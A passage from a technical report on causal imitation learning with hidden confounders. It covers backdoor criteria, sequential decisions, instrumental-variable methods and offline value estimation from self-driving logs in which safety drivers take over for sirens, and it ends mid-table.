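The symbol ⊥ means "independent of". Once the arrows leaving the action are deleted, any remaining association between action and reward must come from shared causes. If conditioning on Z removes that association, behavior cloning with Z as the input, π(x | z) = P(x | z), matches the expert. In the horn example, conditioning on F, B and S together removes it. Without the side view, S, the path X ← H ← S → Y stays open.

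*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) shows that developers can check one set of observations instead of trying every possible set. This set contains all the available observations that influence the action or the reward, directly or indirectly. If it fails, every other set fails too.

Zhang and colleagues apply the criterion to drone recordings of highway traffic, which show positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car ahead. The driver reacts to the light, and the light also affects which acceleration is best, so the task is not imitable. If the light influenced the driver but not the reward, cloning from positions and speeds would match the driver's performance.

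Using an extra observation can also make imitation fail where it would otherwise succeed. In another version of the task, the light no longer affects the reward directly, and the drone also records whether a car in the left lane brakes. That car's braking is a collider because it depends on both the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each imitator's reward distribution and the driver's. It was 0.0018 for a policy that used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 for one that also used the left car's braking.

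Some cues matter only in certain conditions. Jamshidi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that the imitator doesn't know. In heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect the driver's speed, so the imitator can copy the driver there, but not on an open road. The whole task is imitable only if it passes the test in every such context. Taking this kind of knowledge into account makes it NP-hard to decide whether a task is imitable, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

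### Several decisions in a row

A drive involves many decisions, and an early mistake can spoil a later one. Kumor and colleagues construct a small example from two hidden coin flips, U₁ and U₂, each 0 or 1:

- The expert's first action X₁ copies U₁.
- An observation Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂ then appears, and the second action X₂ copies it.
- The reward is 1 if X₁ ⊕ X₂ equals U₂, and 0 otherwise.

The expert always earns 1, because U₁ ⊕ (U₁ ⊕ U₂) = U₂. An imitator that observes Z but neither coin has to guess the first action, because Z arrives only afterward. Z reveals only whether the coins differ, so the imitator cannot use its second action to correct a wrong guess. Every strategy available to it earns 0.5 on average.

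Yet this task satisfies the sequential backdoor, an older condition for estimating the effects of a series of actions. That condition treats later actions as set from outside. If X₂ is set this way, U₁ can affect the reward only through X₁, so the first action seems to need no further information. But the imitator chooses X₂ by looking at Z, which depends on U₁. This creates the path X₁ ← U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y, which the older condition leaves out.

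Kumor and colleagues' sequential π-backdoor criterion includes such paths by working backward:

1. Choose a set of observations for the last action and apply the single-decision test.
2. Redraw the diagram with the imitator in charge of that action. Delete every arrow into the action, and draw new arrows from the chosen observations.
3. Test the previous action X_i in the redrawn diagram. It passes if (X_i ⊥ Y | Z_i) holds without the arrows leaving X_i, or if X_i no longer influences Y at all.
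4. Redraw again and continue back to the first action.

In the coin example, the second action passes with Z as its input. The redrawn diagram contains the arrow from Z to X₂, so the first action has an open path to the reward. Only conditioning on Z would close that path, but the imitator has not yet observed Z when it takes the first action.

The alternative in step 3 covers early mistakes that a later action can undo. A car may choose the wrong lane because it missed a radio report of roadworks, then read a sign in time to change lanes. If the later choice depends only on the sign, the first one no longer matters. Kumor and colleagues simulated 10,000 random worlds with this kind of structure. On average, the imitator's expected reward differed from the expert's by 0.04% when it used the inputs chosen by their criterion and by 0.26% when it used everything it observed.

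Whether an earlier action passes the test can depend on the inputs chosen for a later one, so testing each action separately may wrongly reject an imitable task. Kumor and colleagues give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs for all the actions whenever they exist, without trying every combination.

### What a failed test means

Both π-backdoor criteria are complete, meaning that a task is imitable if and only if it passes. For any diagram that fails, one can construct a world that fits the diagram but in which the imitator fails to match the demonstrator. No method can therefore guarantee a match from the data and the diagram alone.

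The gap may be much smaller in the actual world than in the constructed one. Kumor and colleagues also cloned experts in 10,000 random worlds that shared a non-imitable diagram, and the average gap was only 0.19%, compared with half the maximum reward in the coin example. But random worlds are a poor guide to cases like the siren, because a siren strongly affects both the driver's decision and the danger.

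The data can also rule out the worst worlds. Zhang and colleagues describe a task that fails the test, in which the expert earns a reward of 1 in 82% of cases. The records include the reward and an intermediate variable that carries the action's whole effect. From these, a learner can calculate that always choosing action 0 would also earn 1 in 82% of cases, which matches the expert's reward without copying the expert's behavior. If nobody recorded the reward, another measured variable can sometimes replace it, provided all of the action's influence on the reward passes through that variable.

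### Wind, a compass and longer tasks

The earlier example of a simulated robot in a windy maze shows how the theory works over hundreds of steps. The robot's hidden heading and the wind both affect its compass, and the wind also affects whether the robot reaches the goal. The compass is therefore a collider on the path from the action through heading, compass and wind to the reward, so the criterion excludes it.

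*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* includes an example small enough to calculate exactly. A robot at a junction can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds three times in four in any weather. The wind blows a quarter of the time during training. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, faces the sheltered one two times in three, and succeeds 75% of the time. The imitator's compass shows the wrong route whenever the wind blows. A policy that follows the compass succeeds 69% of the time in training, but only 40% once the wind blows three-quarters of the time. A policy that ignores the compass and takes the sheltered route two times in three matches the expert's success rate in any wind, with 58% in the windier conditions. Weighting some training situations more heavily would not stop a learner from following the compass, because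 the compass predicts the expert's choice in every situation.

The full criterion is slow for long tasks. Choosing the inputs for 2,000 steps took 4.1 hours, and the number of inputs grew with every step. The researchers therefore solve the problem for a short stretch of k + 1 steps and reuse the answer throughout, so the policy receives only the selected variables from the last k steps. They prove that this sliding window satisfies the full criterion if all direct influences on a step, including those through hidden common causes, lie within the previous k steps and the causal structure is the same at every step. With windows of 2 or 10 steps, the calculation took seconds.

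They combined these inputs with behavior cloning and with two methods that let the robot practice. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each of the expert's recorded steps and 0 for each of the robot's own, then applies reinforcement learning. Causal IQ-Learn infers action values that would explain the expert's behavior. The table gives success rates for a four-legged robot and a humanoid.

| Method | Four-legged, medium maze | Four-legged, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
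|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Causal behavior cloning | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary behavior cloning | 0% | 0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

Over the first three mazes, causal behavior cloning fell from 88.9% of the expert's success rate to 71.2% and then 30.8%. Successful runs took longer in each successive maze, so small errors had more time to build up, but the third maze also had a robot that is harder to control. The two new methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate, but that average pools all the mazes, so the easier ones count most. In the humanoid's medium maze, Causal SQIL reached 73% and Causal IQ-Learn 57%. The expert rarely solved the last maze, so comparisons with it there mean little.

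The zeros for ordinary cloning depend on the test setup, in which the disturbances changed between training and testing. Before that change, the ordinary versions of the practice-based methods did about as well as the causal ones. The strength of the distortion also matters. In the four-legged robot's medium maze, ordinary SQIL succeeded in 80.2% of runs when the compass was distorted at 15% of full strength, and in none at 50%. Leaving out a feature is worthwhile if its relationship to the expert's actions will change a lot, but otherwise doing so can discard useful information.

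The theory's guarantee for imitable tasks also does not cover the maze results. The researchers acknowledge that hiding the heading breaks the full condition, so the causal policies only approximate the expert's behavior.

The assumptions are harder to meet for driving. Somebody has to draw the diagram, and if they leave out an arrow from a hidden cause to the driver's action, the chosen inputs can be wrong. The window can also be too short. At ten steps per second, ten steps cover one second, but a siren may influence a driver for half a minute and a destination for the whole trip. The researchers say the window cannot handle persistent hidden goals or the intentions of other agents.

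### Planning for the worst case

If developers can neither rule out hidden causes nor find a set of inputs that passes, they can still use partial identification, which gives a range of possible effects for each action. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues apply it to tasks in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the action and a fresh hidden influence at each step.

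For rewards between 0 and 1, let R(s, x) be the average reward if somebody sets action x in state s, and R̃(s, x) the average when the expert chose x there. Then

R̃(s, x) · P(x | s) ≤ R(s, x) ≤ R̃(s, x) · P(x | s) + 1 − P(x | s)

In the earlier example, cars stood at the kerb on 170 approaches, and the driver let the test car drive on at 97 of them (57%). Suppose that all 97 crossings were safe, and that a safe crossing earns 1 and an unsafe one 0. If the car had also driven on at the other 73 approaches, anywhere from none to all of those crossings might have been safe. The true average for driving on therefore lies between 0.57 and 1, although the recorded average is 1. Similar bounds apply to the probability of each next state.

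The imitator then looks for a policy that does at least as well as the expert in the worst world within these bounds. Ruan and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general if hidden causes affect both the rewards and the next states, because any policy does worse than the expert in some world that fits the data. If hidden causes affect only one of the two, their methods can sometimes find a policy guaranteed to match or beat the expert, but only if the expert's calculated worst-case advantage is zero or less. When only the rewards are confounded, this cannot happen in a task with a single decision, as their one-step example implies. The imitator has to make up the difference by steering toward better states later.

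In a driving simulation where only the expert knew about slippery roads, the worst-case method earned more reward than ordinary imitation. It also did best on a treatment task built from intensive care records. In both tests, the researchers assumed that the hidden cause affected only the rewards or only the next states. A siren affects both, since it changes the danger of driving on and what the cameras will show next. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a different use of extra assumptions, in which partial knowledge of the reward lets an imitator outperform the expert.

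### The siren, with the gate as a decision

Once the safety driver has left, the test car must make the driver's two decisions, whether a takeover is necessary (the gate) and whether to brake. Suppose the driver brakes after every takeover and the car otherwise drives on. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the siren to the cars at the kerb, the gate and the reward, which reflects safety. Arrows also run from the gate to braking and from braking to the reward.

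The check starts with braking, which passes with the gate as its input because the gate is the only cause of braking. The rule "brake if there is a takeover" therefore copies the driver perfectly. The gate is next. In the redrawn diagram it still influences the reward through braking, and the path gate ← siren → reward stays open even after conditioning on the cars at the kerb. The gate therefore fails, and the task is not imitable. Basing the braking on the cars at the kerb instead of the gate would not help, because braking would then fail through the path braking ← gate ← siren → reward.

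A developer who treated the takeover flag as an ordinary input would run only the first check. The resulting policy would predict braking perfectly in the log but would never brake once the driver had left, because nobody would set the flag. This is the same error as the brake-light one in the earlier thought experiment.

The next table shows how changes to the example affect the result, assuming the driver's other reasons for taking over don't separately affect the reward.

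| Change | Imitable? |
|---|---|
| A microphone that registers every siren | Yes |
| A detector that misses some sirens | No |
| An overseer who sees only the car's video | Yes, but the car matches a less informed overseer |
| A dispatcher's call replaces the siren, and the reward covers only safety | Yes |
| The same call, but the reward also covers following instructions | No |
| The driver stays and keeps control of the gate | Yes, because the car has to imitate only the braking |

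The two dispatcher rows differ only in what the developers count as success. If the reward covers only safety, a car that returns to the depot at random times can match the driver's results, even though it misses every call. Developers therefore have to write down everything they want from the car before the test.

The criterion also cannot be used to rank partial improvements. With the imperfect siren detector described earlier, the car braked for about 65 in 100 sirens, up from 35, but the task fails the criterion with or without the detector.

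## Using past observations to infer hidden context and remove shared noise

An agent with memory can sometimes infer a cue its sensors don't register, because the cue affects what happens over the following seconds or minutes. Past observations can also help remove the effects of disturbances that neither the human nor the agent knows about, such as gusts of wind.

### A context that lasts for the whole trip

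Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down for ice that is not visible. A self-driving car without the forecast can still detect the ice indirectly, because its wheels slip when it brakes. Suppose the road is icy on 10% of trips, and the wheels slip 60% of the time when the car brakes on ice and 20% of the time when it brakes on a dry road. If they slip each of the first four times the car brakes, the probability of ice rises from 10% to 90%.

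*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which each episode has a fixed context that the expert knows and the learner does not. The learner's policy uses the history of states and actions so far. If that history eventually reveals the context, the learner can act as the expert would from then on. Its average reward per step then approaches the expert's as the episode gets longer, even if its first actions were guesses.

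### Why cloned policies misread their own mistakes

A policy trained by behavior cloning often fails to use history in this way. One example is a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers (arms), only one of which is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one and pulls it 90% of the time. After each pull, a light shows green for the correct arm or red for the wrong one, but it is right only 70% of the time. The log contains the expert's pulls and the light's colors, but not which arm was correct.

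In this log, the expert's pulls are better evidence of which arm is correct than the light is, and behavior cloning teaches the learner to use both. The learner then acts alone, pulling arm 1 at random, and the light turns red. The next table shows the probability the learner should assign to arm 1 being correct, and the probability it assigns if it treats its own pulls as the expert's.

| The learner's pulls so far | Own pulls ignored | Own pulls treated as the expert's |
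|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Arm 1, red light | 30% | 79% |
| Arm 1 twice, red light both times | 16% | 94% |

The cloned learner becomes more confident in arm 1 with each red light, because it counts its own pull as strong evidence for the arm and the light as weak evidence against it. Swamy and colleagues express the difference in two formulas for the probability of a context c given the history h:

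cloned: p(c | h) ∝ p(c) · Π_i π_E(a_i | s_i, c) · P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c)

correct: p(c | h) ∝ p(c) · Π_i P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c)

Here s_i and a_i are the state and action at step i, π_E is the expert's policy, and P is the probability of the next state. In the bandit, the next state is the color of the light. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and Π multiplies the terms for all past steps. The correct formula leaves out π_E because the learner chose its actions without knowing the context c. In causal terms, those actions are interventions, do(a_i), so the learner can infer c only from their effects.

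Ortega and colleagues call this error a delusion, and their two-box example involved it too. They also ran the calculation on a five-armed bandit, with an expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, the cloned formula settled on a wrong arm twice, while the correct formula ended on the best arm all three times.

Whether a cloned learner recovers can depend on a small difference in the setup. In the two-armed example, a learner that has settled on the wrong arm eventually leaves it if the light is right more than 90% of the time, which is the expert's own accuracy. If the light is right less often than that, the learner can repeat the wrong arm forever. Swamy and colleagues found similarly sharp transitions with five arms and 2,000 pulls per episode. The cloned formula did well in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's pulls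 were then weaker evidence. The correct formula matched the expert in every setting except when the feedback was pure chance.

Those bandit results come from applying the formulas with known probabilities, not from trained networks. Vuorio and colleagues also trained a network with memory on demonstrations from the five-armed bandit. Its choices closely matched those of the cloned formula, and it did much worse than the expert when acting alone.

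This matters for mixed-control data because the human's past actions are evidence of ice, while the agent's are not. A policy that receives past actions therefore also needs a record of who chose each one. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about chatbots, where the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. In their imagined example, a fast-food assistant guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, treats the guess as fact, and returns to it even after the customer says the menu is tacos.

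### Expert labels during the agent's own runs

Expert labels collected during the agent's own runs remove this error. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the agent predicts the expert's next action, then chooses and takes its own action. The expert reveals what they would have done, and training penalizes the agent for giving that action a low probability. Because the history now contains the agent's own mistakes, the agent learns that they reveal nothing about the context. A safety driver who knows about the ice could provide such labels, but ordinary takeovers provide them only for the steps under human control.

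Swamy and colleagues prove that this difference persists in long episodes. In the long run, an on-policy learner's average reward is at most H · ε below the expert's, where ε is the learner's remaining error late in the episode and H is the most reward the expert can lose while recovering from one mistake. For behavior cloning, the corresponding bound is the sum of all errors over the episode, so early errors continue to count. They illustrate this with a learner that walks along a cliff and falls off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The risk per step shrinks toward zero, but the chance of still being on the cliff after 99 steps is only 1%.

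The cliff example also shows that the on-policy guarantee is useful only if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. A learner that has to skid a few times before it can infer that the road is icy may crash at the first bend. An average over a long episode would hide this risk, because it gives early mistakes little weight.

Tests on simulated robots agree with the theory. In one, a running robot had to hold a target speed that only the expert knew, while the learner observed only whether it was too fast or too slow. Giving the behavior-cloning policy the last five steps of history made it worse. History caused no sharp drop for an on-policy learner, which eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without. The on-policy learners also received expert labels for at least 180 extra runs, so their overall lead partly reflects more data. More data cannot explain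 why history harmed behavior cloning, because the versions with and without history used the same 25 demonstrations.

### Inferring the context without asking the expert

Recorded demonstrations cannot simply replace the expert in counterfactual teaching. If the agent picks a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would follow. Another recording that begins with the agent's action may come from an episode with a different context. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

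Vuorio and colleagues avoid it by letting the agent practice in the environment. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent acts without knowing the context, and a network learns to infer the context from how the environment responds.
2. The same network estimates the context in each of the expert's recorded episodes.
3. Behavior cloning trains a policy that takes the current state and the estimated context as its input.
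4. In use, the agent alternates between updating its estimate and acting on it.

The agent's practice actions do not depend on the context, so the network in step 1 cannot learn to treat actions as evidence of the context. In the icy road example, the network would learn what wheel slip indicates about the road. The policy would then learn from the demonstrations how people drive when the wheels slip.

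The experiments tested the method on a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden goal. The method clearly outperformed ordinary behavior cloning with memory. It matched DAgger, the standard algorithm for querying an expert during the agent's own runs, on two of the three tasks and came close on the third. The experiments used an unlimited supply of demonstrations, so they do not show how much data the method needs.

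Vuorio and colleagues also prove that demonstrations alone can be enough, but only if each one is infinitely long and visits every combination of state and action infinitely often. Safety drivers' logs will not meet that condition, because good drivers avoid most of the situations in which a car would need correcting. The context must also stay fixed throughout the episode, which Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for driving, where conditions can change from one section of road to the next.

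### Noise that neither party knows about

In the other examples so far, the expert knew the context and responded to it correctly, but the quadcopter pilot did not intend the swerves recorded in the wind. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) also gives the examples of a car with sticky brakes and of shared control, in which an assistance system alters a person's commands. If the log stores only the executed command, the assistance distorts the record of what the person wanted, as the wind does.

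Noise that lasts from one step to the next does not average out as independent noise would, because it moves the vehicle and then also affects the next recorded action. Suppose a drone should fly along a line, and the pilot always tries to steer back by the full distance to it. A gust shifts the drone by one meter and is still blowing a moment later, when it shifts the recorded correction by one meter in the same direction. Positive numbers mean meters to the right, and the four cases are equally common. The example ignores the effect of earlier steering on the drone's position.

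| Earlier position | Gust | Current position | Recorded correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

When the drone is two meters to the right, the recorded correction is only one meter to the left. Behavior cloning therefore learns to steer back by half the distance, and more recordings would not change this.

### How an instrument removes the noise

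Economists have long handled this kind of problem with instrumental variables, or instruments, which are sources of variation unrelated to the hidden cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* explains the idea with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel prices affect ticket prices but not how many people want to fly, so if sales fall when expensive fuel raises ticket prices, the fall reflects the real effect of price.

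A valid instrument must meet three conditions:

- It is unrelated to the hidden cause. (Fuel prices do not depend on holidays.)
- It is related to the variable whose effect is in question. (Fuel prices affect ticket prices.)
- It affects the outcome only through that variable. (Fuel prices affect sales only through ticket prices.)

For the drone, the earlier position can serve as the instrument because it is unrelated to the later gust, it helps determine the current position, and the pilot responds only to the current position. In the two rows where the drone started one meter to the right, the average current position is +1 and the average correction is −1. In the other two rows, the averages are −1 and +1. The gusts cancel within each pair of rows, so comparing the pairs recovers the pilot's true rule of steering back by the full distance.

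Swamy and colleagues turn this into two algorithms for cases in which each disturbance affects two consecutive actions. DoubIL uses a simulator to generate new current states from earlier ones, so that the noise in the state no longer matches the noise in the recorded action. ResiduIL needs only the recordings. It trains the policy against a second network that searches for earlier states after which the policy's errors do not average to zero. Both compared favorably with behavior cloning on simulated control tasks. They can work even when the previous section's graphical criteria identify no suitable inputs, because they also assume that the noise is added to the expert's intended action.

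### Handling hidden context and noise together

A safety driver may know about ice while a crosswind disturbs the car. DML-IL, the algorithm of Shao and colleagues, covers such combinations. In their model, introduced at the start of the report, the recorded action at step t is

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + e_t

where s_t is the state, u_t is the expert's private context, and e_t is the noise, which averages to zero. The context may change during the episode. Let h_t be the history up to step t, meaning all recorded states and earlier actions. The learner cannot copy π_E exactly without u_t, so its target is π(h_t), the average action the expert would intend given that history.

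Behavior cloning misses this target because the recent history contains traces of the noise. Suppose, however, that the noise at one step is unrelated to the noise k steps earlier. The older history h_{t−k} then contains no information about e_t, and the target policy satisfies

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

E[… | h_{t−k}] means the average over all moments that share the same history up to k steps ago. The equation, a conditional moment restriction, requires the policy's errors to average to zero within each group of moments that share such a history. In the drone example, the groups are the pairs of rows with the same earlier position. Steering back by the full distance leaves errors of +1 and −1 in each pair, which cancel. The cloned policy steers back by half, which leaves an average error of −0.5 in one pair and +0.5 in the other, so it violates the restriction.

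DML-IL uses two stages to look for a policy that satisfies the restriction. First, it trains a model to generate the next k steps from an older history. Then it trains the policy to predict the expert's next action from these generated histories instead of the recorded ones. A generated history starts from the same past as the recorded one but does not contain the particular gusts that distorted the recorded action.

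### What the guarantee depends on

Shao and colleagues prove that the expert's total expected reward exceeds the learner's by at most

T² · (c · ε · ν + 2δ)

T is the number of steps, ε is how far the learned policy is from satisfying the restriction, and c describes how strongly a change in the intended action shows through the noise. ν is larger when the older history is a weaker instrument, and it grows with k because older events carry less information about the current state. δ measures how much of the expert's private context the history does not reveal.

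The formula is more useful for showing what affects performance than for predicting it. If each step earns between 0 and 1, a policy can lose at most 500 points in a 500-step episode. When δ is 0.001, the bound is already 500, so it guarantees nothing beyond that maximum.

The tests used a simulation of the airline example and three simulated robots that had to follow a changing target speed despite noise. With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps, DML-IL outperformed the alternatives in all four tasks. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer the context. Behavior cloning, with or without history, did little better than random actions in the airline task. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL's advantage over ResiduIL in the airline task almost disappeared, because observations that old provide little information about the current season.

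These conditions suited the method. Shao and colleagues generated noise that became completely independent after k steps. They also rescaled the robots' recorded positions by the target speed so that the history would contain traces of that speed. In a real log, the noise may not become independent this way, and the history may not contain traces of a hidden cue.

Users also have to tell the algorithm how many steps the noise lasts, k. Setting k too high keeps the instrument valid but weakens it. Setting it too low can ruin the result, as the researchers showed in a further experiment where the noise lasted 10 steps and they gave the algorithm smaller values. Rewards are scaled so that 1 is the performance of an expert without noise and 0 is that of a random policy.

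| Value of k given to DML-IL | Running robot | Airline tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Shao and colleagues write that data generally cannot confirm the right value, so users must rely on what they know about the task. If a wind blew steadily for a whole flight, no value would work, because every earlier state would contain the wind's effects. The noise must also be additive, which they consider unrealistic for much of healthcare.

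### Testing whether an instrument is valid

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to use the data to find a suitable earlier state. Their method, C2L, tests candidate states one by one, starting with the most recent. For each candidate, it finds a rule that predicts the action from the current state with errors that average to zero at every value of the candidate. It then checks whether the candidate is fully independent of the errors, including their spread.

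The drone example shows why the spread matters. The earlier position is a valid instrument and leads to the rule of steering back by the full distance, which leaves errors of +1 and −1 equally often wherever the drone started. The current position would be an invalid instrument because the gust has affected it. Using it leads to the rule of steering back by half the distance. The errors still average to zero at each position, but they are +1 or −1 when the drone is on the line and zero when it is two meters away, so the test would reject the current position.

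The test cannot detect invalid instruments if all relationships are linear and all noise is normally distributed, because errors uncorrelated with the candidate are then also independent of it. Otherwise, Zeng and colleagues prove under further technical conditions that only valid instruments pass, given unlimited data. In three simulated tasks, C2L eventually picked a valid state more than 80% of the time for every noise distribution they tried.

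Policies trained with the chosen states also did better than behavior cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL. They did better even in versions of the tasks without confounding, so some of the advantage must come from something other than a better instrument.

### Noisy measurements of the hidden cue

Sometimes the agent can measure the cue only poorly, as when it uses wheel slip to estimate road grip. A cloned policy that relies on such readings can go wrong if the sensors change after training.

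Bo and Ghassami propose a method for this situation, CausIL, which learns the action the expert would take most often if someone set the current state to s, across all the hidden conditions that occur in the population. Behavior cloning instead learns the most common action in recorded moments when the state happened to be s, and the conditions in those moments may have been unusual. To account for this difference, CausIL uses the previous state and the noisy measurement as indirect indicators of the hidden condition. Neither has to be accurate, but together they must vary enough to distinguish the possible conditions.

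The researchers tested CausIL on real vital signs from intensive care, with lactate as the hidden condition. The records did not include treatments, so they simulated the doctors' decisions. When they changed the measurement error between training and testing, errors rose sharply for a cloned policy that used the measurement, while CausIL remained stable.

The drawback of this stability is that the finished policy uses only the current state, so it treats an icy road and a dry one alike if the recorded state is the same. It also picks the most common action, which handles rare dangers poorly. If there were sirens at 10% of junctions, its target would be to drive on at every junction.

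### Cues that leave no trace

None of these methods can recover a cue that affects nothing the agent observes. If a dispatcher phones a safety driver, who then turns off the planned route, the car's history contains no evidence of the call until the driver acts. Swamy and colleagues restrict their study of hidden contexts to fixed ones partly for this reason, since a learner cannot accumulate evidence about a context that keeps changing and shows up for only a single step. A siren is an intermediate case, because a car that cannot hear it may still see other motorists pull over a few seconds before the ambulance arrives.

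If the agent cannot infer the cue, it can at least stop trying to copy the actions that depend on it. Weihs and colleagues, who devised the row of doors described earlier, propose training on a mixture of imitation and reward:

loss = w · imitation loss + (1 − w) · reward loss

with w = exp(−α · d). A separate auxiliary policy learns by imitation alone from the agent's observations, and d measures how far its choices are from the expert's in the current situation. The constant α sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. Where the auxiliary policy can match the expert, w is close to 1 and the agent imitates. Where it cannot, the agent learns mainly from reward.

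In the example with four doors, the auxiliary policy can only guess among the three unlocked ones, so it gives the expert's choice a probability of one third. With α = 4, the weight on imitation is (1/3)⁴, or about 1%. The agent then learns from reward to avoid the unlocked doors and work out the code.

An undertrained auxiliary policy or an erratic expert also produces a large d, which lowers the weight. The method would then discard demonstrations that the agent could have learned from.

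With sirens, the method would give very little weight to the corrections that only a human could supply. The imitator in the earlier example gives braking a probability of 3% at junctions without cars at the kerb, so when the driver brakes there for a siren, that correction gets a weight of only 3% even with α = 1. The car would no longer learn to brake at random, but it would have to learn about ambulances from reward. It cannot practise on real ones, so the reward would have to come from a simulator that includes ambulances or from the log of past takeovers.

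## Learning the value of actions from mixed human and agent control

To learn about ambulances from past takeovers, the car must estimate each action's value, the total reward it can expect after taking that action. A complete log contains both the action the car proposed at each step and the action that reached the controls. A siren the car cannot hear affects these two actions differently.

The car computes its proposal from its observation and from random numbers that its own software draws, so a siren cannot change the proposal unless it changes the observation. The proposal is therefore unconfounded given the observation. The executed action is confounded, because the siren affects what the driver does when in control, and because the gate lets the car's proposal pass mostly when there is no siren.

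### The bias in a single step

A siren sounded on 80 of the 170 approaches with cars at the kerb. The driver took over and braked on 72 of those 80 and on one of the other 90, and the car drove on at the remaining 97. Suppose driving on scores 1 if no ambulance is coming and 0 if one is, while braking scores 0.9 if no ambulance is coming and 0.7 if one is.

| Action | Score without a siren | Score with a siren | True value | Average in the log |
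|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The true value is the average score if the car took the same action on all 170 approaches. The log average covers only the approaches on which that action occurred:

true value of a = Σ_u y(a, u) · P(u | o)

log average for a = Σ_u y(a, u) · P(u | o, a)

Here y(a, u) is the score of action a when the hidden cue is u, and o is the observation. A siren sounded on 47% of approaches to these junctions, but on 8% of those where the car drove on and 99% of those where the driver braked. Braking is the better action at these junctions, but driving on ranks first in the log, and would still rank first in a larger log.

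In the earlier example, the penalty for takeovers taught the car to slow down at such junctions, but scoring the outcomes teaches it to drive on, because the driver prevented 72 of the 80 near misses.

Deleting the takeovers would leave the 97 approaches that the gate let pass, with their inflated average of 0.92. The forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a similar example. One action earns 1/3 on average and another earns 1/2, ignoring the discount for later rewards. The first sometimes leads to a state where a person always interrupts. If the developers delete every interrupted episode, the first action appears to earn 2/3, so the agent chooses it and gets interrupted more often.

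Zhu and colleagues correct such averages by reweighting the log. Their method needs a record of an intermediate variable that carries the action's whole effect, such as the dose a patient actually takes, which can differ from the dose the doctor prescribed. The hidden cue can influence both the prescription and the outcome, but it must influence the dose only through the prescription. Every combination of prescription and dose must also occur in the data. A car's brakes respond almost exactly to the command, so a driving log would contain few of the mismatches the method needs.

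### What logged proposals add

If a car always makes the same proposal for the same observation, developers can't compare different proposals for that observation. Suppose the car proposes braking at a random half of the junctions with cars at the kerb, and its software logs each proposal and the probability of choosing it. The car would otherwise always propose driving on, so the change adds delay but little danger. Suppose also that the driver never overrides a proposal to brake.

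Proposals to brake then lead to an average score of 0.806. This is the true value of braking, because the car always carries out these proposals and the siren does not affect which junctions get them.

Proposals to drive on lead to an average score of 0.825. This is also an unbiased estimate, but of the value of proposing to drive on while a driver is ready to brake for ambulances. Without the driver, the same proposals would score 0.53. A developer who chose the action by comparing 0.825 with 0.806 and then removed the driver would have picked the wrong one.

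The random proposal can also serve as an instrument, like the earlier position in the drone example. Proposing to drive on raises the average score by 0.019 and raises the share of approaches on which the car drives on by 57 percentage points. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.034, the average advantage of driving on over braking at the junctions where the driver would allow it. This assumes that the proposal affects the score only through the executed action, which is false if a driver overriding the car brakes later than the car would have by itself.

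Randomized proposals thus reveal the value of braking, and the value of driving on where the driver permits it. They give no information about the value of driving on at the 73 junctions where the driver would take over, 72 of which have a siren.

### Bounds when the cue stays hidden

Developers can still limit what happens at those 73 junctions by assuming that the cue shifts the driver's choice only so far. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, measure this shift with a ratio:

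Γ = the largest value of P(a | o, u) / P(a | o, u′)

The numerator and denominator are the probabilities of the same action, given the same observation, under two values of the hidden cue. The cue has no influence on the action if Γ is 1, and can make an action at most five times as likely if Γ is 5.

To apply this to driving on, let q be the unknown share of the 170 crossings that would be safe if the car drove on every time. The log contains 89 safe crossings and 8 unsafe ones. The driver therefore let the car drive on in 89/(170q) of the cases where that was safe, and in 8/(170(1 − q)) of the cases where it was not. Neither fraction may be more than Γ times the other. Solving for q gives

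89 / (89 + 8Γ) ≤ q ≤ 89Γ / (89Γ + 8)

The bounds also can't go beyond 0.52, which is the value if all 73 missing crossings were unsafe, or 0.95, if all were safe.

| Assumed Γ | Lowest value of driving on | Highest value of driving on |
|---|---|---|
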